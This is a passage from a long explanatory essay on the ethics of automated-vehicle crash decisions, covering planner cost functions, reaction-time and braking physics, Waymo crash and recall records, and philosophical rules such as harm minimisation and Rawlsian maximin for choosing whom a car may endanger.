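The first result is surprising, since few cyclists would choose the closest pass, but the formulas help to explain it. A car one metre closer than the cyclist's safety threshold lowers the cyclist's score at that moment only from 1 to 0.82. Following for ten seconds beyond the driver's patience lowers the driver's score to 0.14, and following too closely for too long lowers the cyclist's score at the same rate. Since the software averages over time, a brief close pass lowers the scores little compared with a long wait. The ranking therefore depends heavily on constants that the researchers chose for illustration, as well as on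 the weights.

The balance factor does not prevent this, because it depends on the weights and not on the trajectory. For any given weights, it multiplies all four scores by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. It can discourage designers from giving someone a very low weight, but once the weights are set it cannot protect that person from a particular manoeuvre.

Suryana and colleagues present the score as a way to expose such conflicts, and do not claim that the car should break the law. They also leave open how to choose the weights. In their interviews, reported in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), 18 experts on automated vehicles consistently put safety first, were flexible about traffic rules in some contexts, and weighed efficiency and comfort against each other. A minimum passing distance, written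 as a hard constraint, would fit these priorities better than equal weights. It would rule out the small-gap overtake before scoring, and the car could then use the score to choose among the other three trajectories.

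## What can be decided in the last second, and how often it matters

Engineers have to address the moral question before the car sets out, by putting a minimum passing distance, a risk limit or a ranking of rules into the software. When a pedestrian steps out from between two vans, the car measures distances and speeds, puts them into formulas that people wrote months earlier, and follows the resulting trajectory.

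People usually make allowances for a driver who swerves in a panic, because the driver had no time to think. An engineer who decides how much an uninvolved cyclist's injuries should count has weeks to think, can ask colleagues and lawyers, and knows that the same setting will govern thousands of cars, so the engineer has less excuse for a careless choice. But the driver can see the street, while the engineer has to choose for situations nobody has seen yet, using only the information the car can collect in time.

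### The time budget

Before the car can slow down for the pedestrian, it has to sense and classify them, predict their movement, plan a response and apply the brakes. A laser scanner that rotates ten times a second can take up to 0.1 seconds to sweep across the gap where the pedestrian has appeared. The software may then need several scans to tell a person from a wing mirror or a bag. Prediction needs at least two measurements, because a single position does not show which way someone is moving. The planner works in cycles, each lasting a tenth of a second in the Munich design, so new information may have to wait for the next one. Finally, the brakes need time to build up pressure.

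The delay determines how fast the car is going when it hits the pedestrian:

v_impact² = v² − 2b(d − v·t)

Here v is the car's speed, b is its braking deceleration, d is the distance to the pedestrian and t is the total delay. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead, the delay is 0.1 seconds and the brakes slow the car at 8 m/s². The car covers 1.4 metres before it starts to brake, which leaves 8.6 metres. About 0.9 seconds after the pedestrian appeared, the car hits them at 7.4 m/s (about 27 km/h). The table shows the effect of other delays.

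| Delay (seconds) | Distance before braking (metres) | Impact speed (km/h) | Share of the car's original energy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 21 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 27 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 32 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 36 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 43 | 75% |
| 0.72 or more | 10 | 50 | 100% |

Every extra tenth of a second of delay leaves the car with another 11 or 12% of its original energy at impact. The whole process from sensing to braking would probably take longer than 0.1 seconds. If sensing took 0.05 seconds, classification and prediction 0.1, planning 0.05 and the brakes 0.15, the total would be 0.35 seconds and the impact speed about 38 km/h. A human driver who needed a second to react would hit the pedestrian at 50 km/h.

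Slowing down before the vans, as Koschi's method requires, helps even more than a shorter delay. With the same delay of 0.1 seconds, a car at 40 km/h stops in less than nine metres and hits no one.

### What can go wrong in under a second

Rules that protect pedestrians work only if the software recognises a pedestrian. When a van hides all but a person's shoulder and leg, the software might label the person as an unknown object for the first few cycles. Under Gerdes and Thornton's three rules, hitting another vehicle is worse than hitting any other kind of object, so during that time the car would steer at the person to avoid a parked car. Designers can prevent this by making the software treat every unidentified object as a person, but the car will then sometimes brake hard for a plastic bag.

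Predictions can also change from one cycle to the next. Suppose the software forecasts that the pedestrian will walk on, so the planner steers right, but a tenth of a second later it forecasts that the pedestrian will step back, so the planner steers left for another tenth. Even if the tyres push the car sideways at 8 m/s² each time, the car moves only eight centimetres sideways while travelling 2.8 metres forward without slowing. If it starts to brake only then, it hits the pedestrian at about 36 km/h, compared with 27 if it had braked from the start. Engineers can discourage this switching by adding a penalty for changing the plan, but if the penalty is too high, the car keeps to its plan even after the pedestrian has moved.

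Sometimes the solver does not finish in time. The designers must decide in advance whether the car should then use the best trajectory found so far, fall back on an earlier fail-safe trajectory, or brake. The order of the search can matter as much as the cost function. If the software evaluates braking before swerving and the search is interrupted, the car brakes, even if a completed search would have led it to swerve.

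The tyres set a further limit, because braking and steering draw on the same grip. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total, the two have to satisfy

braking² + steering² ≤ 8²

A car that brakes as hard as it can has no grip left for steering, while one that brakes at 6 m/s² can still accelerate sideways at about 5.3 m/s². If the car uses all its grip to steer, it can move about 1.5 metres sideways before it reaches the pedestrian. A car 1.8 metres wide that is heading straight for someone has to move about 1.2 metres to miss, so the swerve could just avoid the pedestrian. But the car would still be travelling at about 50 km/h, and if it then hit the cyclist, the impact would carry 3.5 times as much energy as hitting the pedestrian at 27 km/h. In the original example, both collisions had a severity of 0.5, which understated the relative harm of swerving.

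### Braking as the default

Hölzer argues that a vehicle facing a crash should brake by default rather than swerve. (He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, but wrote the article as a doctoral researcher.) His main reason is that the risks of swerving are uncertain. A swerving car moves among other road users, who may react unpredictably and some of whom its sensors may have missed. If it leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. The software would have to estimate these extra risks and establish that they were acceptable.

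International rules already take a similar approach. Hölzer explains that UN Regulation 157 allows an automated lane-keeping system to swerve only if the manoeuvre is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users, does not cause a collision with anyone in the vehicle's predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably hard. The regulation covers systems that can ask a human to take over, but a request made moments before a collision is useless, so the software must still decide. Hölzer thinks Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving implies a similar test. The law requires the system to avoid and reduce harm, and a swerve can meet that requirement only if the software can predict the result well enough.

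Braking has practical advantages too. It makes almost any collision that follows less severe, however the software has classified the object ahead. The car can also start braking while the planner is still comparing trajectories, and ease off later if steering turns out to be better.

On fast roads, however, a strict rule to brake and never swerve would lead to avoidable deaths. A car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, while the distance it needs to move 1.2 metres sideways grows only in proportion to speed. At 50 km/h, stopping takes about 12 metres and the sideways move about 8; at 100 km/h, they take about 48 and 15. These figures leave out all delays. If someone is standing on a country road 30 metres ahead, a car that brakes from 100 km/h hits them at about 61 km/h. If the next lane is empty, the car could swerve and miss them.

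The three conditions would permit that swerve, and Hölzer presents braking as the right response only until vehicles can manage the uncertainty. Pek and Althoff's BMW made a similar swerve in a staged test, but in ordinary traffic it is less certain that a lane is empty.

Hölzer also claims that braking is the most effective way to reduce risk because it minimises uncertainty, but minimising uncertainty does not always minimise risk. In the street with the vans, braking has an expected harm of 0.40. Suppose there is no cyclist, and swerving has a 10% probability of hitting somebody the sensors have missed, with a severity of 0.9. Swerving then has an expected harm of only 0.09, although its outcome is harder to predict. The case for braking is stronger if the software cannot estimate that probability reliably, or if harm to an uninvolved person should count for more.

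Braking can also endanger people behind the car. In Phoenix in May 2025, a Waymo driverless taxi braked suddenly for a cat. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, several cars then ran into the taxi and each other. Nobody was hurt, and the cat ran away after the taxi hit it. A car that brakes by default therefore needs some limit on what it makes an emergency stop for.

Stopping and waiting for help also has drawbacks. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that put out the traffic lights across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated each dark junction as a four-way stop, and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before moving. Requests came in faster than the staff could answer, so cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights flashing while other drivers went round them.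 The cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions without a crash.

### The dispute over whether dilemmas matter

Some critics think that engineers should stop discussing unavoidable collisions. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* calls the arguments about them too contrived to be of practical use, and opposes using them to inform engineering or policy. David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, goes further, and too far, in calling the trolley problem a myth. He argues that an autonomous car should in theory never reach a situation in which it cannot prevent the accident (Caradisiac, *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, 2026), but other people can always create one, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed with the car surrounded by traffic on a motorway.

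*Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* summarises a more careful objection from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. He argues that trolley cases treat vehicle design as a purely moral problem, when it also needs political agreement and has legal consequences. They also take outcomes for granted, such as a heavy person stopping the trolley, when an engineer can't be certain of them. Even researchers who use these cases in experiments accept part of the criticism. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* says that the cases largely exaggerate the decisions vehicles will face, and suggests studying everyday ones, such as how aggressively a car should overtake.

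Noah Goodall, who devised the example of the two motorcyclists, has argued for replacing trolley problems with risk management. On this view, a vehicle makes moral choices throughout its journey, such as where to position itself between the lorry and the cyclist.

*From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (De Freitas, Censi and colleagues, 2021) makes another proposal, which is to test vehicles for common sense. Its starting point is that a human driving test can be short because examiners presume that people will behave sensibly in situations the test leaves out. Automated vehicles probably should not get the same benefit of the doubt. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles, the researchers want vehicles to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable under real conditions. A car that passes cyclists at a different distance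 every time would fail on uniformity even if it never touched one.

Such tests would cover far more of a vehicle's driving than trolley cases do. But they do not settle what is reasonable when a manoeuvre that is safer for one person is more dangerous for another, so designers still need a ranking or weights. Censi's own rulebooks are one way to write down such a ranking.

Companies have said little in public about whom their vehicles would hit. *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) examined 86 business and technical documents from 29 companies that had permits to test vehicles in California. The researchers looked for 21 ethical issues, first by reading the documents and then with text-mining software. More than half of the 238 academic articles they also reviewed mentioned the trolley problem. Some of the companies' documents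 alluded to such dilemmas, but none addressed them directly. The companies seemed to favour designs with the least risk of liability, relying on traffic rules, quick investigations and collision avoidance.

This is weak evidence that the companies saw no problem. Martinho and colleagues point out that the companies wrote the documents for investors, customers and regulators, and may have left out some of what they do. A company that had chosen how its cars should divide harm between a cyclist and a passenger would have good commercial reasons not to publish its choice.

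In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) rejects four arguments against using trolley cases, including that the cases will not happen and that they differ morally from real collisions. Trolley cases are worth keeping partly because they can expose faults in a design. The street with the vans showed that the Munich planner's harm cost can favour steering at a cyclist who was in no danger. The same formula also helps to decide how close the car passes to cyclists in ordinary driving, when the probabilities are much smaller and the fault is harder to notice.

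Trolley cases are less useful for choosing the numbers in a design, because they leave out the uncertainty that those numbers have to reflect. They also don't help a company decide how much effort to put into rare emergencies, which depends partly on what vehicles encounter on the road.

### Evidence from vehicles on the road

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company estimates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives its figures for crashes that caused any injury.

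| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |

Rear-end crashes fell least, by 48%, and make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. One would expect this of cars that rarely hit others but cannot stop others from hitting them.

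These are Waymo's figures about its own cars, although anyone can check them against public crash reports. They leave out freeways, and the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its own car, so the comparison would not include a collision between two other vehicles that a Waymo car caused by swerving or braking.

Outside researchers have reached a similar but smaller estimate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covering about 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, and human drivers had 4.06. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. Quartz (2026) adds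 that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

Individual crash reports can sometimes show whether a car had to choose between people, which crash rates cannot. Understanding AI examined all 45 Waymo crashes between mid-February and mid-August 2025 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 24 of them, another vehicle ran into a stationary Waymo, and in seven more, another vehicle hit a moving Waymo from behind. Three happened when a passenger opened a door into a passing bicycle or scooter, and one when a wheel came off. None of the crashes described involved a choice of which person to hit. The closest was a crash in which braking for a cat put people behind the car at risk.

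A crash in California on 23 January 2026 closely resembles the example of the street with the vans. According to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, a Waymo car hit a child who ran across a street in Santa Monica from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. It happened during drop-off at a nearby school, with other children and a crossing guard close by. The agency is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for the location, including whether it kept to the speed limit, rather than whether it should have hit somebody else.

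None of the Waymo crashes that American regulators have investigated is known to have involved a real choice of whom to endanger. The crash in Romania, in which a Tesla avoided a fallen person and hit an oncoming car, comes closer. It shows that such conflicts can occur, but not that the software had detected both parties and compared the harm to each.

Regulators have instead found cars breaking ordinary traffic rules. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces this to a conflict between an instruction to stay stationary and an instruction not to get in the way of priority vehicles such as buses. After an update changed how the software predicted other road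 users' behaviour, it sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo changed the software so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying still. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

This was a ranking error, and finding it did not require an invented trolley case. It stayed hidden until a change elsewhere in the software brought the two instructions into conflict. Designers who check a ranking only when they write it could miss the same kind of fault.

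A car also needs correct facts to apply the correct ranking. On 12 January 2026, after Waymo had installed the new software, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation board, reports that the assistant replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

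In November 2026, the road safety agency opened a formal query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the software fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. In one of the 19 violations the Austin school district recorded, a car drove on while a student was crossing the street. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the query is not a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

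Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice on the same day. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo counted 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision or injury, but California banned the cars from its freeways because people were working in some of the closed lanes.

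This record suggests that developers should give more attention to school buses, roadworks and speed near parked cars than to choosing between victims. But such choices may still be common enough to matter. Even if none of Waymo's 271.3 million miles had included one, by a standard statistical rule the true rate could be as high as three in that distance, or about 1.1 per 100 million miles. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so if automated vehicles drove all of them, that rate would produce about 35,000 such choices annually. This is an upper limit, and the real number may be far smaller.

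Nobody outside the company can confirm the assumption of zero either, because no crash report is filed when a car steers away from one person and narrowly misses another. Developers could narrow the range by publishing how often their planners find no trajectory that avoids everyone.

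## Whom a vehicle may hit when a collision is unavoidable

A car's designers decide what it does when its planner finds no trajectory that avoids everyone, however rarely that happens. In the street with the vans, the car can brake in its lane, which gives the pedestrian an expected harm of 0.40, or swerve, which gives the cyclist an expected harm of 0.30. Harm minimisation favours swerving. A duty not to harm may forbid swerving, depending on whether a car that stays in its lane harms the pedestrian or merely fails to save them.

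### Whose act a collision is

If the car is like Foot's tram driver, it already threatens the pedestrian. Its duty not to injure the pedestrian then conflicts with its duty not to injure the cyclist, and it may steer towards the cyclist because the expected harm is lower. If the car is like Thomson's bystander, who kills nobody by leaving the switch alone, the pedestrian has only a claim to be saved. The cyclist's claim not to be injured is stronger, so swerving would wrong the cyclist.

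Philosophers disagree about who acts when software drives a car, and Woollard describes several of their views. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves deny that the car is a moral agent, because a moral agent must act on beliefs about moral reasons and a car has no beliefs. List thinks a car could have beliefs in the sense that a company does. Nyholm suggests that the matter may not be settled yet.

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, also deny that cars are moral agents. They compare a self-driving car to an imaginary coffee machine whose program determines whom it serves. If the machine serves young men and never old women, people will see this as discrimination, although the machine has no concept of age or sex. Its makers therefore have to limit the harm it can do, but the machine makes no moral decisions.

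If so, the duty not to harm belongs to the people who design the car and put it on the road. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, think a designer is arguably closer to Thomson's bystander than to Foot's driver. Like the bystander, a designer is outside the vehicle and in no danger. But the bystander had no part in sending the trolley down the track, whereas the company released the car, and its software brought the car to the vans at 50 km/h. This makes the company more like the driver. In that case, the duty not to harm does not by itself forbid the swerve, and a designer who wants to forbid it needs another reason to protect the cyclist.

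A programmer also has to justify making a vehicle swerve, whereas a driver who swerves in panic may be excused. Santoni de Sio (2017), in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, explains that an excuse removes a person's blame but leaves the act wrong, while a justification makes the act lawful.

### The least total harm

The simplest justification is that the swerve is likely to cause less harm. Hübner and White explain that Gogoll and Müller defend this rule without assuming utilitarianism. Suppose every owner can choose between a car that puts its occupants first and one that minimises harm to everyone. The first is better for its owner whatever other people choose, so owners tend to choose it, even those who would accept the second if everyone else did. But everyone is worse off when all cars put their occupants first than when all cars minimise harm. Gogoll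 and Müller therefore want one compulsory rule.

To find that rule, they ask what a self-interested person would choose without knowing their own position in a future accident. Someone equally likely to be the pedestrian or the cyclist faces an expected harm of 0.20 if the car brakes and 0.15 if it swerves, so they would prefer the swerve. The economist John Harsanyi used similar reasoning to argue that a just society maximises average welfare. But the assumption of equal chances is doubtful on the road, because people who cycle everywhere know they are unlikely to be inside the car.

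Hübner and White object that the same reasoning would support John Harris's "survival lottery". In this thought experiment, whenever two or more patients need different organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random for doctors to kill. Fewer people die, and everyone has a better chance of a long life, yet most people find the scheme unacceptable.

The comparison with the lottery is weaker in the street with the vans. The doctors would kill a donor to help patients whose illnesses they did not cause, whereas the car is itself about to injure the pedestrian. The lottery is closer to cases in which the danger comes from elsewhere, such as when a car could save five people from a runaway lorry by pushing someone else into the lorry's path.

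English courts have also resisted justifying a killing by the number of lives it saves. Santoni de Sio describes the case of Dudley and Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors who killed a dying companion for food. In 1884 a court convicted them of murder, although the Queen later reduced their sentence to six months in prison. In 2000 the Court of Appeal did allow surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that one would die. That case differs from the cyclist's because the condition of the twin who died was killing her sister, she would have died soon anyway, and judges had approved the operation in advance.

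Another difficulty with adding up harms is that enough small ones can outweigh a large one. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, gives the example of a driver who must either permanently damage a cyclist's arm or start a rock slide that wrecks a thousand empty parked cars. Kauppinen thinks the driver should start the rock slide, and would count a harm only if it is serious enough in comparison with the gravest harm at stake. The Munich planner partly does this by counting only serious injuries.

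### Protecting people who are not involved

Hübner and White argue that the car should minimise harm among people already involved in a crash, but must not draw anyone else into it. The car may not drive into a roadside café or a pedestrian on the pavement, however many lives this would save on the road. They offer two ways to decide who is uninvolved, but do not choose between them.

One approach is to ask who would be unharmed if the car took no action. These uninvolved people have a right not to be injured, which outranks other people's right to be saved. The cyclist is uninvolved, so the car brakes rather than hit the cyclist.

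The other test is what people can reasonably expect. Thomson imagined a trolley heading for five railway workers who had accepted the danger for higher pay. The only other track held a picnicker whom the mayor had invited there and promised safety. She thought the picnicker had the stronger claim, at least against the mayor. Similarly, a person in a café expects to be safe from cars and has not chosen to enter traffic. A cyclist on the road and the pedestrian who steps into it have both chosen to enter traffic, so they count as involved. Harm minimisation then applies to them, and the car swerves. The two tests therefore lead to opposite decisions in the street with the vans.

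Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, concludes, more strictly, that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. Lawlor argues that this holds even if diverting the trolley is right in the standard case, because moral and legal responsibilities are distributed differently on the road.

The first test is difficult to apply because a moving car has no obvious way of taking no action. On a bend, a car that stops steering leaves the road. If "no action" means continuing with the current plan, and the car was already moving into the cyclist's lane, the cyclist is in danger and the pedestrian is uninvolved. Designers have to choose a baseline, and that choice determines who is protected. Full braking in the lane is a sensible baseline because other people can see the lane and predict what the car will do. Hübner and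 White make a similar argument for fixed rules, which other drivers can anticipate more easily than the result of a complicated calculation.

### Responsibility for creating the danger

Kauppinen would first ask who created the danger. In one of his cases, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver, Ricky, can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks Ricky must not steer at Sven, even though three people are on the road and only one is on the footpath. The students do not deserve to be hurt, but they took a risk, and it would be unfair for Sven to be harmed for it.

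In a second case, three marathon runners follow a misleading sign and jump over a barrier into traffic, believing the road is closed. They could not have known they were creating a danger, so their rights are as strong as those of Ned, the one person the driver could hit instead. Here Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards Ned. Hübner and White's first test would protect Ned, because he is safe if the car stays on course.

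Kauppinen considers people responsible for a dangerous situation if they could have known that they might create it, could have acted differently without an unreasonable burden, and acted voluntarily. Anyone who can shift the danger should normally shift it towards the responsible person. Harm minimisation applies only when responsibility does not settle the matter. If an adult steps out from between the vans while looking at a phone, all three conditions are met and the car brakes, but if a small child runs out after a ball, they are not all met and the car swerves towards the cyclist.

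No present vehicle can reliably tell these cases apart. Kauppinen accepts that the software would need to infer what people are thinking from subtle cues, and suggests that human drivers might take over where collisions with people are likely. This would not help in the street with the vans, because a driver who needs a second to react hits the pedestrian before braking and has no time to judge whether the pedestrian was careless. Human judgement about responsibility is useful after a crash but offers little advantage over software in the second before it.

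### The worst-off first

In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, Leben (2017) adapts John Rawls's idea of a fair agreement. Rawls argued that people behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing who they would turn out to be, would choose principles that make the worst position as good as possible. Leben applies this "maximin" rule to each person's probability of survival.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through an example. A car can brake and hit four pedestrians, who would each have a 0.05 probability of survival, or swerve into a wall, which would leave its passenger with 0.01. Anyone the car does not endanger has a probability of 0.99. The software proceeds as follows:

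1. It finds the lowest probability of survival for each action, which is 0.05 for braking and 0.01 for swerving.
2. It picks the action for which this figure is higher, so the car brakes.
3. If the figures are equal, it removes them and compares the next-lowest ones. If the actions are still tied at the end, it chooses at random.

The car therefore improves the worst position by four percentage points, but about 3.8 people are expected to die instead of 1.0. If the two low figures were swapped, the car would hit the wall.

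Ties can produce equally strange results, because a small programming detail determines whether the number of victims matters. Suppose the passenger also had a 0.05 probability of survival. If the software removes every 0.05 before comparing again, only figures of 0.99 remain, and it chooses at random between endangering four people and endangering one. If it removes only one 0.05 from each side, it chooses the wall.

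In the example of the street with the vans, one minus a person's expected harm can replace their probability of survival. The worst-off person then has a value of 0.60 if the car brakes and 0.70 if it swerves, so the car swerves. The Munich planner's term for the worst-off person did not include probabilities, so the two options tied.

Leben replies that a person behind the veil might well accept such results, and that any rule produces some counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. The second point is true but does not show that this rule's results are acceptable. Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that we have reason to reject Leben's answer. One problem is that survival is among the basic goods Rawls wanted to distribute fairly, but a probability of survival may not be. People behind the veil would be choosing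 between gambles, and a rational person normally accepts a tiny extra chance of the worst result in return for a large improvement in nearly every other case, which maximin never permits.

The rule also gives an advantage to people who are more vulnerable to injury. Like harm minimisation, it favours hitting a motorcyclist who wears a helmet over one who doesn't. Leben thinks this gives riders little reason to stop wearing helmets, because such choices are rare and helmets help in every other crash.

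### Weighing the claims of each road user

Evans, de Moura and colleagues developed Ethical Valence Theory in France and described it in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). The theory starts from the idea that everyone near the car has a claim on how it behaves. A claim is stronger the more severely the person would be hurt. Each person also has a "valence", a rank that reflects how much society wants to protect them. A "moral profile" determines how the car balances its passengers against everyone else.

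The procedure begins only when every available action would endanger the passengers, endanger someone else or break a traffic rule. The software estimates harm from the change in each person's speed, adjusted for how vulnerable they are. It allows for imperfect control by giving each manoeuvre an 80% or 90% chance of going as planned. Evans and colleagues then compare two profiles:

- **Risk-averse altruism** protects the highest-ranked road user unless this would put the passengers at severe risk.
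- **Threshold egoism** protects the passengers unless this would put someone of higher rank at severe risk.

For people in cars, the researchers set the threshold for a "severe" collision at roughly a 10% probability of serious injury, which corresponds to a speed change of 7.8 m/s in a frontal crash. For pedestrians they use 6.9 m/s.

In one example, the car must hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian ranks highest and the car's own passengers lowest.

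| Profile | Car travelling at 15 m/s | Car travelling at 7.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, the "altruistic" car runs over the young pedestrian because hitting the wall or the other car would put its passengers above the limit. The "egoistic" car hits the wall because any other choice would severely endanger someone of higher rank. The names are therefore misleading in the most dangerous crashes. The sudden switch is also hard to defend, because the car turns towards a pedestrian it is almost certain to hit once a passenger's risk is just above 10%.

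In the street with the vans, neither option severely endangers the passengers. If pedestrians and cyclists have the same rank, the car swerves to protect the pedestrian, who has the stronger claim. If cyclists rank higher, the car brakes. Whether the cyclist was already in danger makes no difference unless the designers include it in the ranking.

Evans and colleagues intend this flexibility because they want a tool for testing which behaviour people will accept, and they leave the choice of ranking and profile to others. But most of the moral judgement lies in the ranking, and their example puts the young and the old ahead of other adults on the same footing. They acknowledge that such rankings conflict with rules against discrimination, and that survey data could threaten people's rights. Ranking by type of road user avoids part of this problem, but it discards much of the information about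 public preferences that the theory was designed to use.

### Redirecting a car and using a person

Paulo and Kirchmair accept that a car may swerve to save a larger group, but not that it may use someone as a means of saving others. In their microcar case, software sends a small car with one passenger into the path of a runaway vehicle to save five pedestrians. This uses the passenger as a means, because the plan works only if the runaway vehicle hits the microcar.

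A planner could check whether a manoeuvre uses a person by removing that person from its model and running the manoeuvre again. Without the microcar, nothing stops the runaway vehicle and the five pedestrians die, so the plan uses the passenger. Without the cyclist, the swerve past the vans still saves the pedestrian, so the ban on using people does not protect the cyclist. Hölzer reports that Paulo and Kirchmair's overarching principle is risk reduction. That principle also favours the swerve, although they want cars to limit active interference as well.

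Hölzer objects that no explanation of why redirecting is permissible has convinced many philosophers, and concludes that designers might do better to drop redirection and have vehicles brake by default. In 2008 Thomson herself abandoned her view that a bystander may redirect the trolley, but her change of mind did not concern Foot's driver. It counts against a swerve only if the company resembles the bystander, and the company's part in creating the danger is a reason to doubt that. Hölzer's objection casts doubt on Paulo and Kirchmair's permission to redirect, but not on their ban on using people.

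### Passengers

Suppose the car in the street could also brake and steer into one of the parked vans. If a 1,500 kg car hits an empty 2,000 kg van at 7.4 m/s (27 km/h), the car's speed changes by about 4.2 m/s, well below Evans and colleagues' limit for a severe frontal crash. If it hits the pedestrian instead, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 7.4 m/s, above the limit for pedestrians. Under almost every position here, the car should hit the van. Only under a rule that put passengers' safety absolutely first would the car hit the pedestrian, probably causing a serious injury, to spare a passenger a bruise.

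The choice is harder when the passengers might die. Kauppinen imagines that Jerry's well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or crash into a ravine. Kauppinen argues that it should normally crash into the ravine because Jerry, though he did nothing wrong, chose to use a heavy machine that he knew might endanger others, while Janey chose only to lie in a park.

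A human driver in Jerry's place might be entitled to save herself, because people may not be morally required to give up their own lives for strangers. The programmer, whose life is not at stake, has no such entitlement. Kauppinen adds that under such a rule, users accept a minute chance of dying on any journey, which is much less demanding than having to drive into a ravine.

Because Jerry is only slightly responsible, Kauppinen suggests that the car could choose at random, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of endangering Jerry and a 1/5 chance of endangering Janey. This would share the danger between them in a way no human driver could. But the car would sometimes steer at Janey, a sunbather, because of a random number, and its makers would find that hard to explain to her family.

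Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that a user whose car crashes did nothing different from the users whose cars did not. Kauppinen answers that bad luck can remove blame without making it fair for someone else to suffer the harm. This answer is persuasive when applied to an owner who could easily have taken the train. It is weaker for someone with no other way to reach a hospital, whom Kauppinen's conditions would exempt, and it does not apply to a child whose parents put them in the car.

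A passenger who boards a car accepts the ordinary risks of the journey, but does not consent to a crash rule that the company keeps secret. Cyclists also knowingly enter traffic, so consent does not distinguish them from passengers. The relevant difference is that the passenger's journey brings a heavy vehicle among unprotected people.

Evans and colleagues see some room for a car to favour its passengers, because passengers may regard it as acting on their behalf, much as they expect drivers to protect their families. That expectation has more force when someone else causes the danger. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, describes an automated car that has stopped for a pedestrian on a crossing when a distracted driver approaches from behind at 30 mph. The car can avoid being hit by moving into the next lane, but the driver may then hit the pedestrian. If the car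 stays, it takes the impact.

Under harm minimisation, the car would stay there even if the crash paralysed its passenger, provided the pedestrian would otherwise die. American common law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, except on people who caused the danger, have a special relationship with the victim or have a contract to help. Goodall thinks a deontologist might require the car to stay if the harm to its passengers is comparable to the harm that staying prevents, but notes that nobody has defined "comparable". The car did not create this danger, and staying would use its passengers as a shield, so its designers have a reason to let it escape that they do not have in Jerry's case. However, a risk of mild whiplash would hardly justify leaving the pedestrian to be run over.

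### How designers' choices differ from trolley cases

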